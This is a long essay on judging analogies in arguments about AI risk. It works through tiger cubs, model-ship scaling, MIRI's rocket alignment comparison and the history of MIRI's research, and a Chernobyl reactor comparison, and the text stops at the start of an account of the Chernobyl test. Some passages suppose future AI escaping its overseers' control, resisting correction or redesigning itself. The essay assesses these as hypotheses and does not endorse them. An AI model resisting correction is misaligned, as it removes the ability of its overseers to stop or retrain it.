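A stronger conclusion needs more support from the rest of the argument. Logic textbooks teach that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, and Bartha's three strengths make that rule more precise. Charles Darwin seems to have been careful about this. In an 1860 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. A critic who wanted to refute him had to deal with those facts, because his case depended so little on the analogy.

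Some comparisons have no conclusion to test. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates arguments by analogy from comparisons that only show that a property exists or explain what a word covers. The example of cigarettes might convince someone who doubts that a technology can do more harm than good. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them is a good way to explain "dual-use" to someone who has never heard the term. Neither comparison implies that AI will behave like a cigarette or a virus, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to show that.

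If the analogy is used to support a conclusion, the claim about the source has to be true, a requirement that also appears among Walton's critical questions. What counts as true depends on the argument. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a person who is kidnapped by music lovers and wakes up with their kidneys connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless the two stay connected for nine months. Thomson expected readers to agree that this person may disconnect, and concluded that a pregnant woman may likewise end her pregnancy. The case can be imaginary because the argument depends only on what readers judge to be right. A forecast, however, needs a source in which something actually happened, so it can't be based on dragons, and anyone who argues from hand-reared tigers should know how often they attack their owners.

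### The mechanism and what it needs

The question about mechanisms comes from Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's prior association. The arguer has to describe the mechanism specifically enough that someone could notice if part of it were missing from the target. For example, "tigers inherit hunting instincts that they can't act on until they are strong enough" is specific enough, while "tigers become dangerous as they grow" is too vague.

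An analogy can still be useful when nobody knows the mechanism, as with Franklin and lightning, but the argument should usually go no further than proposing an experiment, as Franklin's did.

Once the mechanism is clear, the next step is to check whether the target has everything the mechanism depends on. This question comes from Hesse's condition about essential differences and Bartha's about critical ones, and reflects Norton's insistence on investigating the facts. Overall resemblance is a poor guide, as three British court cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The judges reasoned that a manufacturer must take reasonable care if its product could foreseeably harm a consumer who has no chance to examine it first. A court later applied this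 principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

The law treats a lift like a bottle of ginger beer, even though a lift looks much more like a crane. This is because the reason for the ginger beer decision depends on whether the injured person could have checked for the defect. That reason serves as the mechanism in this analogy.

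A difference can also narrow a conclusion without refuting it. Walton points out that Thomson's kidnapped person did nothing to cause the situation. The analogy therefore applies only to pregnancies the woman had no choice about, such as those resulting from rape. The broader conclusion needs another argument.

### Rivals and predictions

An analogy can pass all these tests and still have a rival that passes them equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a clearly superior rival among the things that can defeat an analogical argument. A critic who finds a third case that also resembles the target but leads to a different conclusion is making what Walton calls an argument from counter-analogy. An equally good rival is also a problem, because if two sources are equally close to the target but support opposite conclusions, neither can settle the question.

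"Equally close" should mean that the target meets the conditions each mechanism depends on about equally well, not that both comparisons sound natural. Judging this also requires holding both analogies to the same standard. Barnett agreed that Google Maps is a bad analogy for AI, but asked whether the people who pointed out its flaws applied the same rigour to their own comparison with chimpanzees.

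The last question is whether anyone still needs the analogy. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow sphere of uniform density exerts no gravitational pull on its contents. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. The analogy was a good reason to investigate the idea, but since Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force directly in 1785, nobody has needed gravity to justify the law.

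People testing an analogy's predictions may look only for what the analogy leads them to expect. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks searched for groups of spectral lines with the frequencies of a vibrating string. A misleading analogy can become so entrenched that researchers start producing data to fit it. It helps to write down beforehand which results would count against the analogy. For example, the tiger cub analogy predicts that good behaviour in weak AI systems will not carry over to stronger ones. Researchers can partly check this by comparing successive generations of models. A long series in which behaviour stayed good or improved would count against the analogy.

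### Towing a model ship

Engineers who test model ships answer most of these questions with unusual rigour, and they get different answers for different quantities. Take the earlier example of a 100-metre ship at 10 metres per second and its 4-metre model at 2 metres per second. Water resists a hull in two main ways. The hull makes waves, which takes energy, and the water rubs against its surface. Each effect has its own mechanism, and its own number for comparing one scale with another:

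Froude number = *V* / √(*gL*)

Reynolds number = *VL* / *ν*

*V* is speed, *L* is length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared). *ν* is the kinematic viscosity of water (about one millionth of a square metre per second), which measures how strongly water resists flowing, relative to its density. The Froude number compares the inertia of the moving water with gravity, which shapes the waves. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity, which causes the friction. If all the relevant ratios of forces are the same for the model and the ship, engineers call the two dynamically similar.

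| | Ship | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 m | 4 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reynolds number | 1,000,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

The Froude numbers match, so the model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship, and engineers can scale up its wave resistance. The Reynolds numbers differ by a factor of 125, so they can't scale up its friction in the same way.

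Towing the model faster would not solve the problem. It would have to travel at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, to match the ship's Reynolds number, and its Froude number would then be about 40. Changing the liquid doesn't work either. Wassgren (2016), in *Modeling and Similarity*, calculates that a model at one hundredth of full size would need a liquid with a thousandth of water's viscosity, and no common liquid has that. Kinnas (2020), in *Notes on Similitude*, calls matching both numbers "practically impossible".

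Engineers instead separate the two effects. They tow the model at the right Froude number and measure its total drag. They then calculate the friction, subtract it, and scale up only what remains. Finally they calculate the friction on the full-sized ship and add it back. ITTC's *Resistance Test* (2017), a standard procedure from an international association of towing tanks, gives a formula for the friction coefficient:

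friction coefficient = 0.075 / (log₁₀ of the Reynolds number − 2)²

The friction coefficient comes to about 0.0031 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. To get the force of friction, engineers multiply the coefficient by half the density of water, the square of the speed, and the area of hull under water.

Suppose the model has 3 square metres of hull under water and a total drag of 30 newtons. If we ignore corrections for the hull's shape and roughness, friction accounts for about 18.7 newtons and waves for the other 11.3. Multiplying the wave resistance by 25³, or 15,625, gives about 180,000 newtons for the ship. The ship has 625 times the model's underwater area, and its friction comes to about 140,000 newtons, so its total drag is about 320,000. Multiplying the whole 30 newtons by 15,625 would give about 470,000, nearly 50% too high.

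The method has a good record. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* (1907) recounts how Froude had a naval vessel, the *Greyhound*, towed and found that its resistance agreed very closely with his prediction from a small model. Wassgren reports an error of about ±5% for a modern American frigate tested with a 1/80-scale model.

Even so, naval engineers keep checking the analogy against ships. *Verification and Validation of CFD Based Form Factors as a Combined CFD/EFD Method* (Korkmaz, Werner and Bensow, 2021) explains that towing tanks can't match both numbers at once, so they have to rely on large databases of model tests and sea trials. The developers of the standard 1978 prediction method compared model tests with about a thousand sea trials.

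A model ship is a good analogy for a full-size ship's waves but a bad one for its friction, so an analogy should be judged for a particular purpose rather than in general. Similarly, a tiger cub may be a good comparison for how an AI could outgrow its keeper's control but a poor one for the AI's goals. A change in size can also change which causes matter. Wassgren warns that surface tension matters more at small scales, so an engineer who ignores this when scaling up a small system will get the wrong result. Likewise, effects seen in experiments on small AI systems may disappear as the systems grow, and new ones may appear.

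### What remains when an analogy fails

People often treat the failure of an analogy as evidence that its conclusion is false. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is usually wrong. Let *m* be the chance that the target shares the source's mechanism. Suppose that the conclusion is 80% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't, because 10% is what all the other evidence supports. Then:

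chance of the conclusion = 0.8 × *m* + 0.1 × (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, the chance is 0.4 + 0.05, or 45%. If *m* falls to 0.1, the chance falls to 17%. If somebody finds a critical difference that rules out the mechanism, *m* is zero and the chance is 10%.

So refuting the analogy returns the probability of the conclusion to 10%, the level set by other evidence, but does not disprove it. Showing that AI has nothing like a tiger's instincts would remove one reason to expect it to turn on people, but would not show that it is safe. Similarly, finding a flaw in a reassuring comparison between AI and cars would not show that AI is dangerous. The probability drops below 10% only if the difference between the two things compared is itself evidence against the conclusion, as the cold on Mars is evidence against life there.

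The analogy matters less when other evidence is strong. If the conclusion would be 60% likely without the shared mechanism, then an *m* of 0.5 makes it 70% likely, and completely refuting the analogy lowers that by only ten points.

The formula also helps with collections of analogies. The textbook rule that several analogies for the same conclusion are stronger than one holds only if they have different mechanisms. Suppose two analogies each have an *m* of 0.1, and either mechanism would make the conclusion 80% likely. If the mechanisms are independent, the chance that AI shares at least one of them is 19%, and the conclusion is about 23% likely. If both analogies rely on the same mechanism, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 17%. Tigers, lions and chimpanzees all seem to be dangerous because of inherited instincts, so comparing AI to all three is not much better than comparing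 it to one.

*m* is an input to the formula, and people have to estimate it from what they know about the mechanism and the target. They may reasonably disagree, but they should not raise it just because someone has retold the analogy vividly. Hearing about the tiger cub again gives a listener no new evidence about AI. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for becoming more confident without new evidence can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

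### Which evidence answers which question

A reader can tell how strong a conclusion is just by reading the writer's claims carefully. Answering the other questions requires evidence, and the kind of evidence needed depends on the question.

Historical records can show whether an analogy's claim about its source is true. A historian might find that a famous engineering project succeeded for different reasons than people usually give, or that a disaster had a different cause, and either finding can ruin the analogy. But even an accurate history cannot show that AI works the same way, and writers who know their source well sometimes argue as though it did.

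That step requires comparing mechanisms. This means describing what produces the feature in the source, then examining how developers build and train AI systems to see whether the necessary parts are there. The comparison can reveal a critical difference before anyone runs an experiment, but it is less useful for showing how large an effect will be.

Researchers can test the analogy's predictions by experimenting on trained models and observing systems in use. This gives them direct evidence about those systems. Extrapolating to more capable systems is another analogy, as Manheim pointed out, and researchers then face the naval engineers' problem of working out which measurements will scale.

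Collecting all the relevant cases, as Barnett proposed, can show whether the chosen source is typical. Asking people which comparisons they find apt may also reveal rival comparisons that the writer never considered, although a popular comparison isn't necessarily a close one.

### Whether the questions are too general

Norton's objection to general criteria also applies to this list. The philosopher Adrian Currie, quoted in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, similarly complains that a formal approach "misses where the action is".

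Each field could instead develop its own criteria. For example, some archaeologists infer that ancient rock art represents hallucinations because it resembles the shamanistic images of the San people, which also represent them. The criteria Currie examines for such comparisons include how stable cultural traits are over time and how a culture relates to its environment. These are much more useful to an archaeologist than a general question about mechanisms, but they would not help somebody comparing AI with a tiger.

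The objection is right that the questions cannot replace judgment, but they show which facts to look for. Bartha defends what he calls quasi-formal models on these grounds, as templates with gaps for specialists to fill. In the model ship example, the ITTC procedure covers only conventional ships with a Froude number of up to 0.45, and a separate procedure covers faster ones. No theory of analogy could produce that number, but anyone who asks whether the target has what the mechanism needs will want to know whether such a limit exists.

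Field-specific criteria also take time to develop. Archaeologists worked theirs out over decades of argument, in which both sides appealed to general ideas about scientific method. People who argue about AI alignment have no comparable criteria yet, so general questions are a reasonable place to start.

A harder problem is that a checklist can make a bad analogy look sound, as one of Meinertsen's own examples shows. In 1983 the journalist Michael Kinsley wrote that restricting imports to reduce a balance-of-payments deficit is like putting a thermometer in ice water to bring down a fever. Meinertsen applies the four questions to this argument and finds it reasonable, because bodies and economies both have a kind of health, and some law-like connection plausibly prevents people from changing health by manipulating its indicators.

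But ice water cools the thermometer and leaves the patient unchanged, whereas limits on imports change what people buy and sell. This difference looks critical. The limits may still be bad policy, but the thermometer comparison gives no reason to think so. Meinertsen did ask about the connection, but accepted an answer too vague to be shown wrong. The question about mechanisms is harder to answer because someone has to say what the ice water does. A defender of the comparison would then have to argue that import limits also leave the underlying economy unchanged, and economists have ways to check that.

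## The historical record: the comparison with a Moon rocket

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent years on problems in mathematics and logic that seemed to have little to do with making AI safe. To explain why, its researchers compared their work with planning a flight to the Moon. People have flown to the Moon, so anyone can check the comparison against history. MIRI has also published regular accounts of how its research turned out.

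### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagines a world where people learned to build aircraft before they had calculus or understood how planets move. With enough patience, they might get a rocket into space by trial and error, but pointing its nose at the Moon wouldn't take it there. They would need to work out a curved path between two moving bodies, and their best tools are based on the assumption that rockets travel in straight lines.

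"Rocket alignment" means knowing how to reach any chosen place at all. Soares separates this task from the work of safety engineers, who keep the rocket from exploding and the crew breathing, and from the choice of where on the Moon to land, which other people make. The AI equivalent of rocket alignment is knowing how, in principle, to direct a powerful system at a chosen goal.

Soares suggests that the first rocket theorists might begin with an easier problem. At what angle and speed must a cannon fire a ball for it to keep circling the Earth, if the Earth is a perfect sphere with no air? People who can't solve this problem probably aren't ready to plan a Moon landing, even though nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons.

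Newton's physics makes it easy. A ball moving in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*. Near the ground, gravity accelerates everything at *g*, or 9.8 metres per second squared. The ball stays in orbit if the two are equal, so:

*v* = √(*g* × *r*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

The cannon should therefore point horizontally and fire at 7.9 kilometres per second. The calculation includes nothing about rockets, yet real satellites in low orbits travel at nearly this speed. MIRI hoped for similar results about AI, simple enough to prove in an idealised case and still roughly true in practice.

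Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) makes the same argument through two characters. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso is a sceptic who thinks that pilots can steer as they go. Between them, the essay and the dialogue match rocketry to AI like this:

| Rocketry without Newton | AI alignment |
|---|---|
| building a rocket that reaches space | building highly capable AI |
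| choosing a landing site | deciding what to use AI for |
| plotting a course | directing an AI at a goal |
| putting a cannonball into orbit ("tiling positions") | "tiling agents" |
| missing calculus ("logical undiscreteness") | missing theory of logical uncertainty |
| a round Earth with no air | toy models of reasoning |
| hitting the Moon if fuel and wind were no concern | getting an enormously powerful computer to make as much diamond as possible |

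Tiling agents are programs that create successors they can trust to keep the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. The quadrillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so in standard probability theory the chance that it is a 7 is either zero or one. Somebody who hasn't calculated it would sensibly say one in ten. The standard theories of rational agents don't allow that estimate, because they assume the agent has already drawn every logical conclusion.

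Soares thought that without a theory of such estimates, researchers couldn't analyse real systems well enough to know whether they were aligned, just as people without calculus couldn't discuss curved paths. He did not expect an AI to cause a disaster by mishandling the estimates.

### What the history of rocketry supports

Moon missions depended on Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, which he published in 1687, more than two centuries before Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. Apollo 11's engine burned for about six minutes to leave Earth orbit, and the spacecraft then coasted for about three days, or 260,000 seconds. If its speed at the start had been wrong by 10 metres per second, about a tenth of one percent, that alone would have put it some 2,600 kilometres from where it should have been, which is more than the Moon's radius of 1,740 kilometres. The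 crew could correct small errors on the way, but they didn't have enough fuel to correct large ones.

But theory was only part of the work. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a 2022 post by a researcher formerly at the AI company Conjecture, describes what else was needed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen because gunpowder and ordinary fuels held too little energy. Hardly anyone noticed, and most people ignored Goddard's rockets too. By the 1930s, several groups in Europe were trying new propellants. One of these, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and could blow off fingers. Other propellants combined the fuel and the oxidiser in a single molecule, but those with enough energy to be useful were liable to explode at random, and chemists mostly gave up on them.

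Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which he published in 1903, shows how far theory could help with this search. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, then:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at start / mass at end)

To reach the cannonball's 7.9 kilometres per second with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres per second, a rocket must start with about 24 times its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, roughly what hydrogen and oxygen can achieve, it must start with only 6 times its final mass. Engineers could therefore learn from the equation that they wanted a fast exhaust, but not which chemicals would destroy the launch pad.

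The post's other main example, heat-resistant materials, is less relevant. The post describes tiles that had to survive temperatures from −155°C to 1,650°C, and a material called reinforced carbon-carbon. Both protected the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, twelve years after the first Moon landing, and never went beyond Earth orbit. Returning from the Moon also required heat protection, but the Apollo capsules used a different kind of shield, which charred and wore away. The post also lists its author's memory among its sources, so its details call for some caution.

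Even some of the theory needed for aiming developed alongside the rockets. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, astrodynamics, which applies the mechanics of planets to spacecraft, only really developed from the 1930s, starting with Samuel Herrick's work. Goddard had already launched his first rockets by then.

The post then asks what someone who had to reach the Moon should have done in earlier centuries. In 1800 they might have guessed that better chemistry, materials and orbital mechanics would help, but not much more specific than that. It would have been a mistake to scold chemists for not working directly on Moon flight, or to stop all theoretical work on orbits. In 1400 they could not have made a sensible list of projects, because nobody had yet developed systematic science.

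Newton was trying to explain planets, tides and falling bodies, not to design a spacecraft, so the history supports MIRI less than it first appears to. His success shows that a distant technology may need deep theory, but not that a group can set out to find that theory and know where to look. Soares saw this difficulty and wrote that, without hindsight, the first rocket theorists might have spent their time on the aether or on Aristotle's physics.

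A complete theory of motion has not ended trial and error either. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) discusses a SpaceX rocket that blew up before reaching orbit, more than three centuries after Newton published his laws of motion.

### Differences between rockets and AI

The most damaging difference is that astronomers could test Newton's theory in the sky long before anyone flew there. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its true acceleration follows from the distance to the Moon and the time it takes to go round:

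4π² × 384,000,000 / 2,360,000² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

The figures agree, so people had good evidence that the same law holds on the ground and in space. AI researchers have no superhuman minds to observe. MIRI's mathematicians could check that a theorem was valid, but not that it described the machines they were worried about.

Soares comes close to this problem in a footnote to his essay. He imagines a planet where clouds hide everything in the sky but the Sun and the Moon, so people understand motion on the ground but don't know that the same laws hold in the sky. Because they can see the Moon, they could still do the calculation described above. They would resemble AI researchers only if the clouds hid the Moon too. They would then need theory more than Newton did, but would have much less chance of telling a right theory from a wrong one until they sent something up.

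Newton also started from a great deal of data, including Galileo's work on falling bodies and Kepler's on the planets. Cannonballs were worth studying because they obey the same laws as planets. Someone who favours theory first could reply that today's neural networks may be unusual among possible minds, so data from them could mislead. That may be true, but an idealised reasoner could be just as unrepresentative. The comparison lacks what Norton calls a fact of analogy, a regularity known to cover both the toy model and the future machine.

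The Moon is also a well-defined target. Its position is known, and people can agree on whether a rocket has landed there. It is much harder to specify what we want from an AI. Soares treated the choice of goal as a separate task and argued that most of the problem is steering reliably towards any goal, even one as simple as making diamond. This division works well for a rocket, since the same equations apply to any landing site, but less well for a neural network, because training forms its abilities and motives together. A theory of tiling agents might explain how a machine keeps a goal, but inner misalignment concerns how training gives it the wrong one.

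Alfonso suggests steering along the way, but Beth suspects that fins will stop working high up, so a pilot could only adjust a course that was already good. She is right about rockets, because fins need air to push against. Developers, by contrast, can stop an AI, examine it and retrain it. They might lose that ability if a system became capable enough to resist them or changed its own design, which no Moon rocket did. Showing that this would happen requires an argument about AI, which the dialogue doesn't give.

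The dialogue also doesn't explain why people couldn't launch some rockets and watch where they go. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that the first serious failure with AI would leave no chance to try again. That was not true of the Moon programmes, which lost several early probes and continued.

Defenders of the dialogue reply that it was meant to describe a kind of work, not to prove any of this. In such work, people try to become less confused about basic questions before they design anything. The defenders say the argument that AI needs this work is in other writings. This is a good defence of most of the dialogue. Readers can learn from the dialogue that MIRI studied tiling agents because they exposed a gap in basic theory, not because it expected future AIs to fail at tiling. Some readers said in the comments that they had not understood this before.

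But Beth goes further and says that an idea for reaching the Moon has roughly a 0% chance of working unless someone can reason rigorously about why it should work in principle. Readers readily believe her because they learned at school that the Earth goes round the Sun and that her physics is right. They have no such knowledge about AI, so the dialogue can leave them more confident in MIRI's position than its argument justifies.

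### Mistakes that make a rocket fly higher

Yudkowsky used rockets to make a different argument in February 2023, on the cryptocurrency show *Bankless*. He accepted that he must be wrong about something, but thought it unlikely that his mistakes made alignment look harder than it is. He said people building their first rocket will certainly get things wrong, but it would be surprising if a mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

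Mistaken assumptions in a design mostly do harm, because the design doesn't take advantage of strength that nobody knew about. A rocket may blow up if its nozzle is weaker than the designer assumed, but it usually just flies as planned if the nozzle is stronger.

Yudkowsky, however, was estimating how hard a problem is, and estimates can err in either direction. Critics point out that a forecaster may foresee an obstacle but not its solution. Someone who worried early on that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft might not have thought of a better heat shield. Similarly, a forecaster who knew only of fuels with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres per second would have calculated from Tsiolkovsky's equation that each kilogram delivered at orbital speed needs about 23 kilograms of propellant. With hydrogen and oxygen it needs about 5, so the forecaster would have been too pessimistic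 by a factor of more than four.

Observers of rocketry did make such mistakes. In 1920 *The New York Times* mocked Goddard for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum. It printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

One reply is that people seldom solve a technical problem without noticing. Makers of light bulbs took decades to move from carbon filaments to tungsten, even though they were looking hard for something better. So nobody should expect to align an AI by luck. That seems right, but it applies to builders who aren't working on the problem. It gives no reason to think that outsiders are more likely to underestimate the difficulty than overestimate it.

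The comparison also depends on which part of AI development corresponds to the rocket's height. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. If height corresponds to the AI's abilities, the rocket did fly higher than knowledgeable observers had predicted. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this makes matters worse, because the surprise was in the AI's abilities and not in its alignment. But then his conclusion depends on a reason for expecting abilities and alignment to differ, which the rocket comparison doesn't provide.

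### What became of MIRI's research

In its own history, MIRI describes 2013 to 2018 as a period of research on foundational mathematics. In 2017 its leaders became more worried that AI smarter than humans might arrive fairly soon, and they added projects that involved much more engineering. Soares was most excited by a project to find practical new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Two years later, MIRI still described its goal as understanding how to "aim" future AI systems.

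In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. It had also gone too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might come. MIRI's research leaders were also still pessimistic about most proposals from other people.

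Tiling agents and logical uncertainty belonged to an older line of work called agent foundations, which continued alongside the new projects, so this verdict did not cover them. The same update recommended two recent pieces of theory. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Both are new ways of thinking about agents, but neither is yet a method for directing a real agent toward a chosen goal.

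MIRI changed direction again in 2023, when it began putting policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. The agent foundations team left in mid-2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided that it was best to part ways (MIRI, 2024). In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

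By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was supporting only "a small amount" of alignment research of its own. Its 2026 budget allotted about $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which included most of its governance work. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described efforts to inform policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt, along with six new papers on technical governance. The posts at the top of MIRI's updates page in November were also about policy and communication.

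This doesn't refute the comparison with rockets, since people can need calculus and still fail to invent it. But success would have been strong evidence for MIRI's approach, and MIRI never got that evidence. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Influencing a discussion is an achievement, but a much smaller one than inventing calculus, which engineers could use to plot a rocket's course.

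The historical timescale is also discouraging if time is short. The Moon landing came 282 years after Newton published his laws of motion. If alignment needs theory as deep as Newton's and companies are only years from superhuman AI, the theory can come first only if someone delays building that AI. This is now MIRI's position. The comparison can therefore support either a research programme or a halt, depending on how much time is left, which we can't learn from the history of rocketry.

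### The six questions applied to rockets

1. **What is the conclusion, and how strong is it?** The modest conclusion is that basic theory about AI may be worth pursuing before it has any obvious use. The comparison supports this. It doesn't support Beth's figure of roughly 0% for less rigorous approaches, or Yudkowsky's view that his own mistakes probably don't make alignment look too hard.

2. **Is the claim about the source true?** Moon missions did need Newton's theory, and it did come first. But the theorists were not trying to reach the Moon, and the engineers who did still needed decades of dangerous experiments. The claim about first-time builders is true of their designs and false of forecasts about what they will achieve.

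3. **What is the mechanism?** This is the comparison's best feature. A spacecraft gets most of its speed early, gravity bends its path, and small errors grow while it coasts. Anyone can see what would have to be true of AI for the same reasoning to apply.

4. **Does AI have what the mechanism needs?** Nobody has shown that it does. AI would need some point after which developers can no longer correct it, and there would have to be a compact theory that people could find and check beforehand. The lack of anything like the planets to check it against is a critical difference for the claim that theory can come first. It is not evidence that alignment is easy.

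5. **Do equally close sources point the other way?** Steam engines do. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot's theory of how efficient such engines could be came in 1824. Steam engines are the closer match if developers can go on adjusting AI systems as they improve, and rockets are closer if there is a point of no return. The choice between them depends on the answer to the fourth question.

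6. **What does the comparison predict, and is there direct evidence?** It predicts that steering methods which work on weak systems will fail when AI leaves familiar conditions. Soares likened the edge of space to the boundary between narrow and general intelligence, and today's language models are already far more general than the systems of 2016. Developers steer them imperfectly, with human ratings and no theory of logical uncertainty, which is hard to square with a chance of roughly zero for systems of this kind. Systems far more capable than their overseers may behave differently, and measuring how well control holds up from one generation of models to the next is a better way to find out than studying rockets.

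## Accident records and assurance practice: the comparison with nuclear reactors

Physicists can calculate how a nuclear reactor behaves, and investigators have written detailed reports on the ones that failed, so a comparison with reactors is easier to test than most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one in Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the problem as getting useful work out of a superintelligent AI, reliably and without a catastrophe. Reactor builders face a similar task, since an inert pile of uranium is safe but generates no power.

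*IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the book and its critics, lists four "curses" that Yudkowsky and Soares find in the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, along with their counterparts in AI:

| Curse | In a reactor | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | the reaction can outrun its operators | an AI can act faster than people can respond |
| Narrow margin | slightly too little and it fizzles, slightly too much and it explodes | a useful AI may be close to one that sets off an intelligence explosion |
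| Self-amplification | neutrons release more neutrons | AI may improve AI |
| Complications | many parts interact in unexpected ways | so do the parts of an AI system |

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI makes itself more capable at an increasing rate. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced". Those pages may slow the book down, but physicists can quantify the mechanism behind the first three curses.

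### How fast a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or disappear into other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. After *n* generations:

number of neutrons = starting number × *k*ⁿ

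The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Operators keep *k* at 1 for steady power and raise it very slightly to increase power, so going past 1 is a normal part of running a reactor.

How dangerous this is depends on how long a generation lasts. More than 99% of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning that they fly out at the moment of fission. In a reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons, a prompt neutron lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65% or so are "delayed". Fragments of the split nuclei release them about 13 seconds later on average, and this small share dominates the average for all neutrons:

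average generation ≈ 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.09 seconds

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, gives a way to check this. Enrico Fermi's team built it from graphite and uranium under the stands of a university sports ground. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the book's online supplement, Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006 on 2 December 1942 and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. At that value of *k*, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Fermi let the reaction double 14 times, a rise of about 16,000-fold over 28 minutes, and then shut it down.

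Using a tenth of a second as a round figure, a graphite reactor at *k* = 1.001 behaves like this:

| | With delayed neutrons | If every neutron were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average generation | 0.1 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Time to double | 69 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Growth in one minute | 1.8 times | about 10²⁶ times |

Any real reactor would be destroyed before reaching the last figure. Prompt generations are even shorter in reactors that use ordinary water to slow neutrons, lasting about a ten-thousandth of a second.

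Delayed neutrons slow the rise in power as long as prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone. At *k* = 1.001, prompt neutrons multiply by 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945, in each generation. Their chains die out unless delayed neutrons start new ones, so how fast the reaction grows depends on how quickly delayed neutrons appear. Once *k* reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt criticality, and the power can rise faster than anyone can respond.

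This is the source of the book's narrow margin, which the supplement gives as "slightly more than half a percent". The number is right, but the supplement describes it as the gap between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. That could mislead, because a power reactor that goes past prompt criticality can burst and burn but doesn't explode like an atomic bomb.

### What happened at Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, is the main international account of the accident. A group of the agency's expert advisers wrote it to correct their own 1986 report.

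Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. If it boils into steam, it absorbs fewer, so *k* rises, the reactor gets hotter and more water boils. In most other reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling makes *k* fall. Calculations after the accident showed that if an RBMK with partly used fuel lost all its water, *k* would rise by 2% to 2.5%, which was four or five times the share of delayed neutrons. The design documents had stated that steam would lower *k*.

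The accident happened during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing to a stop could still power the cooling pumps:

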